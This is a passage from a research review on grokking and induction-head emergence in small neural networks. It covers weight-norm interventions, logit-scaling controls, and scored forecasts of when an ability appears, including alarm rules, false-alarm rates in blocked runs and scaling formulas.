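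### Holding the weight norm fixed

Networks trained under the same conditions tend to grok at nearly the same weight norm, so they may have to reach that norm before they can generalise. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, using networks without attention that added modulo 59. In ordinary runs, the norm at grokking was about 54.6. The researchers repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data, but after memorisation they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

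| Held norm, relative to the usual norm at grokking | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm at which they were held, so they do not have to reach one particular norm. The time they took grew roughly as e^(7.6ρ) for relative norms ρ (shown in the table) up to about 1.25, so adding 0.1 to ρ roughly doubled it. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened that time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

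Several controls support the result. Holding the norm at its usual value caused no delay, so the repeated rescaling itself did not cause the delay seen in other runs. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them train freely changed the timing by no more than about 15%. Stronger weight decay could explain the faster runs at low norms, but not the slow ones, because it only lowers the norm.

The length of the experiment mattered too. Most networks held at 1.30 generalised by step 30,000, but none had grokked within 20,000 steps, which Truong and colleagues had earlier taken to mean that a high norm prevents grokking. Howe's failures may likewise be delays beyond 50,000 epochs. Some networks trained with blocks of ten already had substantial test accuracy when their runs ended.

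The weight norm might affect grokking through something else that changes with it, such as the size of the logits. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the two by holding the norm 15% above its usual value and dividing the logits by a constant before calculating the loss. For addition modulo 59, the higher norm alone raised the median time to grok from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Restoring the logits to their usual size cut this to about 5,200, removing 83% of the delay. For modulus 97, it removed 89%. The time needed to memorise the training data hardly changed.

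With cross-entropy, most of the apparent effect of the norm comes from the size of the logits. This agrees with Prieto and colleagues' account of softmax collapse. It may also explain why Howe's networks could generalise at norms above 100, since the extra loss kept their output probabilities from saturating. With squared error, a higher norm still caused a delay, but the delay was smaller and did not depend on the logits in this way.

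The norm's influence also depends on the network and the task. In a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales activations, clamping any one group of weights changed the timing by at most a factor of about two. On sparse parity, holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening weight decay.

None of this rules out the circuit account, because the norm can affect when a network generalises without determining what it learns. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) supports this distinction. It combined the weight norm of one network with the weight direction (the relative sizes and signs of the weights) of another, then continued training. The frequencies in the final embedding followed the network that supplied the direction.

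### Different routes to the same ability

An intervention can also make a network learn the same ability in a way it normally wouldn't. Chen and colleagues' suppressed models apparently learned another way to handle some grammar. If it had worked equally well, their BLiMP scores would not have fallen, and the experiment would have wrongly suggested that ordinary models don't use syntactic attention. Supplying a structure carries the opposite risk. A network may generalise sooner because the researchers gave it a shortcut, even if something else delays generalisation in ordinary training.

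*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) discourages copying by excluding from the loss the tokens that an induction head could predict, in order to study other forms of in-context learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) encourages induction heads by mixing short repeated passages into early training, and compares the result with training on ordinary text using the same amount of compute.

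The most direct way to check for a different route is to reverse-engineer the altered network and compare its algorithm with the usual one. Howe partly did this by measuring how strongly a few frequencies dominated the embedding. This measurement can show that a network uses waves, but not whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Gradient symmetricity could help distinguish the two, and restricted loss could show whether the altered network's circuit also formed gradually.

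Small and temporary changes are also useful because they leave more of the ordinary training process intact. For this reason, Truong and colleagues' test of a series of fixed norms is more convincing than a test of a single extreme value would be. Grouping for only 2,000 epochs speeds up grokking, which is hard to explain by a shortcut that works only while the extra loss is present. However, the early grouping could still have made the network learn differently from how it would in ordinary training.

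Side effects are a problem even in careful experiments. When Truong and colleagues delayed grokking by preventing spectral entropy from collapsing, they may also have altered the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, so they call their evidence "interventional" and not "causal". They say a fully causal claim would require randomised changes to the representations while controlling everything else that affects training, and that to their knowledge nobody had done this for any proposed mechanism of grokking. Few experiments on neural networks could meet that standard, but researchers can still test the most likely side effects one at a time, as Truong and colleagues did by varying the logits while holding the norm fixed.

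## Forecasting the change from circuits and from loss curves

If researchers can learn more about training from circuits than from loss curves, circuits should also help them predict when a network will improve. Restricted and excluded loss don't allow this prediction, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledged, because there is no known level of either at which the jump must happen. Both losses also depend on the finished network, whereas a forecast can use only measurements made before the change.

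### What a scored forecast requires

Papers on early warnings usually report that a signal came before the jump, but that alone doesn't make the signal a useful warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe set stricter rules for scoring a warning.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Event | The first time the ability passes an absolute standard |
| Alarm | The one warning allowed per run, using only measurements made so far |
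| Lead time | Steps from alarm to event; a late alarm scores zero |
| False-alarm rate | Share of runs without the event in which the alarm goes off |
| Interval coverage | Share of runs whose event falls inside the predicted range |

Howe first dated the jump in each run by a relative threshold, half of that run's best score, but an outlier late in training distorted the date for one model. A forecast's lead time matters as much as its accuracy, because a rule that detects the jump while it is happening can rank the runs perfectly and still give no useful warning.

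Measuring false alarms requires control runs in which the event never happens. A run that ended too early can look like a control, but an alarm in it may have been right. The safest controls are blocked runs, in which the researcher has made the ability impossible to learn. Howe chose alarm thresholds on separate runs, allowed at most 5% of the controls to trigger them, and required at least five controls in each part of the data. Five is a low minimum, because even if none of ten controls triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

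### Thirty runs with one configuration

Howe applied these rules to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The test used 30 two-layer transformers, trained on an artificial language with identical settings but different seeds. Passages recurred at varying distances, so a model could not predict the repeats by copying from a fixed number of tokens back. The event counted as having occurred when a model's loss on the repeat of a random sequence was at least 2 nats lower than on its first appearance, at two checks in a row. A difference of 2 nats means that the model gives the right token about 7.4 times as much probability the second time.

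The circuit signal was the previous-token head, which induction heads build on. Howe's alarm went off when the previous-token score, which measures attention to the token just before, reached 0.10 in the first layer. Researchers can calculate this score at any checkpoint without knowing the final network. For comparison, Howe used hindsight to choose the level of training loss that gave the best warning.

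| Signal | Rank correlation with event time | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The loss threshold ranked the runs just as well because it detected the drop in loss that induction was causing. In one run it was 25 steps late. Howe had planned to compare only the rank correlations, and on that measure forecasting from the circuit had no advantage.

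The events all fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a forecaster who always said 6,525 would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. The circuit signal cut the largest error to about 150 steps. This is a clear improvement, but the spread was small to begin with, and Howe also calls it modest. The loss threshold is the simplest way to use a loss curve, and a rule based on the curve's shape might give an earlier warning. Looking only at repeated passages would probably not help, because the slight copying ability present before the jump was almost unrelated to when the jump happened (a correlation of −0.03).

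The lead time was between 825 and 1,125 steps in every run. The runs therefore differed mainly in how long they took to form the previous-token head, and then took about as long as each other to finish the circuit. Singh and colleagues' networks still improved suddenly when they were given previous-token attention from the start, so the similar lead times don't show that the head alone causes the jump.

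### Tests on unseen configurations

Howe used split-conformal calibration to turn the alarm into a range of training steps in which the event should occur. The method measures a forecast's errors on one set of runs and makes the range wide enough to cover a chosen share of them, here 90%. Calibrating on 15 runs gave a range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, which covered the event in all 15 remaining runs. Howe notes that the calibration runs were not blind. For the next two tests, Howe fixed the whole rule in advance, trained new models and scored them once.

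| Test | Events inside the range | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same configuration, other seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

These results are good but can't establish the rule's coverage precisely. A rule with a true coverage of 80% would cover at least nine of ten runs more than a third of the time.

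The first 15 blocked runs were also an easier test than Howe had intended. Five had only one layer, and ten trained on text without repetition. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in those ten anyway, which would have tested whether the alarm could distinguish those runs from successful ones. The heads never formed, because each token in this language depended only on the one before it, so looking at earlier tokens didn't help a model predict the next one.

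### A language that broke the alarm

Howe therefore used the language mentioned earlier, in which previous-token heads form even when induction is blocked, because the likely next token depends on the token before the current one. These heads set off the alarm in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

A second signal, the early slight rise in copying, was also unreliable alone, giving brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Howe had decided in advance to test the two signals together, raising an alarm only if both were present at the same check. The combined signal gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction did form, it ranked the event times in the correct order, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

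The repair depended on understanding the mechanism. The previous-token head shows that one part of the induction circuit exists, and the slight copying suggests that the model has begun to use it for repetition. Someone who knew only that one attention score usually rose before the jump would have had no obvious reason to add the second condition. But Howe tested the combination on only one language of this kind, and both signals might appear in another without induction following.

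### From a fixed delay to a fraction

The delay of about 975 steps depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate multiplied it by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. The alarm's timing was more consistent as a proportion of the time from the start of training to the event. Across 80 runs in both kinds of language, this proportion had a median of 84% and always fell between 74% and 90%. Multiplying the alarm time by 1.19 therefore gives an estimate of the event time.

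Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a new test. The revised rule predicted that the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. In all five runs at a new learning rate, the event fell inside this range, and blocked runs gave no false alarms.

However, the range for an alarm at step 5,550 runs from about step 6,160 to step 7,550, which is nearly as broad as the whole spread of events in the original 30 runs, so five successes are weak evidence that the rule distinguishes between seeds. The actual multiples are stronger evidence, because they all lay between 1.16 and 1.23. Nobody has explained the 84%, though Howe suspects that it reflects competition for the gradient between induction and other things the model is learning.

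### Failures on grokking runs

Before studying induction, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Many of these runs came from the experiments in which Howe supplied structure to a network or held its weight norm fixed.

On the digits, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, with no false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. It failed when Howe calibrated it on ordinary runs and applied it to runs with a fixed norm or supplied structure. The forecaster used the weight norm to avoid false alarms, and these interventions broke the usual link between the norm and generalisation. Forecasts based on the norm alone also failed, with a median warning of zero steps. A measure of what the network represented still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, and combining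 it with a range of suitable norms from earlier experiments gave 12,400.

On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%. Some networks that never generalised showed more signs of progress than successful ones did before their jump. This seriously limits the case for circuits, because researchers understand the circuit for modular addition best. Some of the apparent failures might have generalised with more training, which would have made their alarms correct. Networks with a high weight norm did generalise with more training in Truong, Doan and colleagues' experiments.

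Howe also tested a measure that needed no correct answers and at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs it gave false alarms, and it turned out to mostly detect whether Howe had intervened on the run.

Other grokking signals, including Xu's commutator defect, have not met these standards. Truong and colleagues used spectral entropy to estimate the time remaining before grokking, and their formula explained 54% of the variance. They report about 12,000 steps of warning, but they count from when the estimate first came within 20% of the true value, which nobody can identify until the network has grokked.

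### Forecasts from the training settings

Researchers can also predict timing before training starts, without examining either a circuit or a loss curve. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on ordinary text with various batch sizes and context lengths. They found that induction heads begin to form after about

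U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23%, but the model then reads 55% more text before the heads form. Doubling the context length cuts the updates by 35% and increases the text by 30%.

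Model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The predicted and observed amounts of text had a correlation of 0.986, and the timing varied little when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each. However, the amounts ranged so widely that individual predictions could have sizeable errors despite the high correlation. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about step 390. Howe found almost no induction in Pythia models at step 512, so the prediction was too early by at least a quarter of the true time.

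This formula can compare configurations before training, but it predicts the same generalisation time for every seed. Howe's alarm can distinguish between seeds, but only once most of the wait for generalisation is over.

Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all. They varied how often a token from earlier in the text reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it. Both mattered, but reliability mattered more. According to their fitted boundary, if 10% of positions contained a repeated token, the same token had to follow it about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% did, the same token had to follow about 89% of the time. Researchers could use this boundary to design blocked runs by choosing text in which induction heads should not form.

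For grokking, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fitted a similar formula to two-hidden-layer networks without attention:

T ∝ H^−0.27 D^−2.04 η^−0.50 λ^−0.64,

where T is the time to grok, H the network's width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes grokking about four times as fast, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula explained 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the time.

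Repeated runs with different seeds typically varied by only 8%, so most of the formula's error must come from effects of the settings that it leaves out. The formula also describes only the runs that grokked. Nearly all configurations with weight decay of at least 1 grokked within 150,000 steps, but fewer than 60% did with weight decay of 0.1. A researcher would therefore need to predict whether a network will grok before using the formula to predict when it will.

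### Early oscillations in the loss

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to use a network's first 400 training steps to predict whether it would grok. They trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and on the five-object rearrangement task. In one example, the network fitted its training data within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to generalise, so a reliable prediction at step 400 would have saved most of the computation on runs that would fail to generalise.

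Notsawo and colleagues filtered the slow downward trend out of the training loss and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations, which is the sum of their squared sizes. They did this for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Across these combinations, the energy varied in a similar pattern to validation accuracy after 10,000 steps, so they proposed early oscillations as a sign of later grokking.

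The loss curve may therefore contain useful information that a threshold on the loss value would miss. But a resemblance between two patterns is not enough for a scored forecast, which also needs a set alarm level and a measured error rate. Notsawo and colleagues also found that high learning rates could increase the oscillations without producing grokking. Tian and colleagues later saw sudden spikes in the training loss of networks whose validation accuracy stayed low, which is another reason to test such signals on failed runs.

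With a 10,000-step limit, a slow network also looks the same as one that will never generalise. Notsawo and colleagues found that the time to generalise followed a power law in the share of data used for training. They used this law to estimate how long to wait at each data size, then added 1,000 steps before calling a run a failure. This is more careful than using one limit for every data size, but other settings can also delay grokking.

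### From small models to public language models

Howe's successful forecasts cover one ability in small models and depend on a precursor that researchers already knew from studying the circuit. Most abilities have no known precursor. Developers also usually train a large model only once, so they have no runs with different seeds for calibration and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. Howe suggests they could create blocked runs by removing the training examples an ability depends on.

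Evidence from public models supports the order of events but not yet the forecasts. In five Pythia models, the previous-token head had formed by step 512, when induction was still almost absent. By step 1,000, the next saved checkpoint, induction was strong in all five. Howe found the same order in two generations of OLMo, another family of open models. These checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the timing of the previous-token head predicts differences between runs.

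Howe also objected that public collections contain only one run per configuration. That is no longer true of Pythia, because *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The checkpoint gap between steps 512 and 1,000 remains, so the extra seeds help little with induction, but researchers could use them to test forecasts of abilities that appear later.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* shows why such forecasts would be useful. In Pythia runs with ten seeds, the same ability appeared at very different times, and in some small models it never appeared. Inserting the attention patterns from the first checkpoint with an ability into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. The patterns therefore contributed to the ability, but both had formed in the same interval between checkpoints. An advance warning would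 require more frequent checkpoints or an earlier sign that the patterns were about to form.
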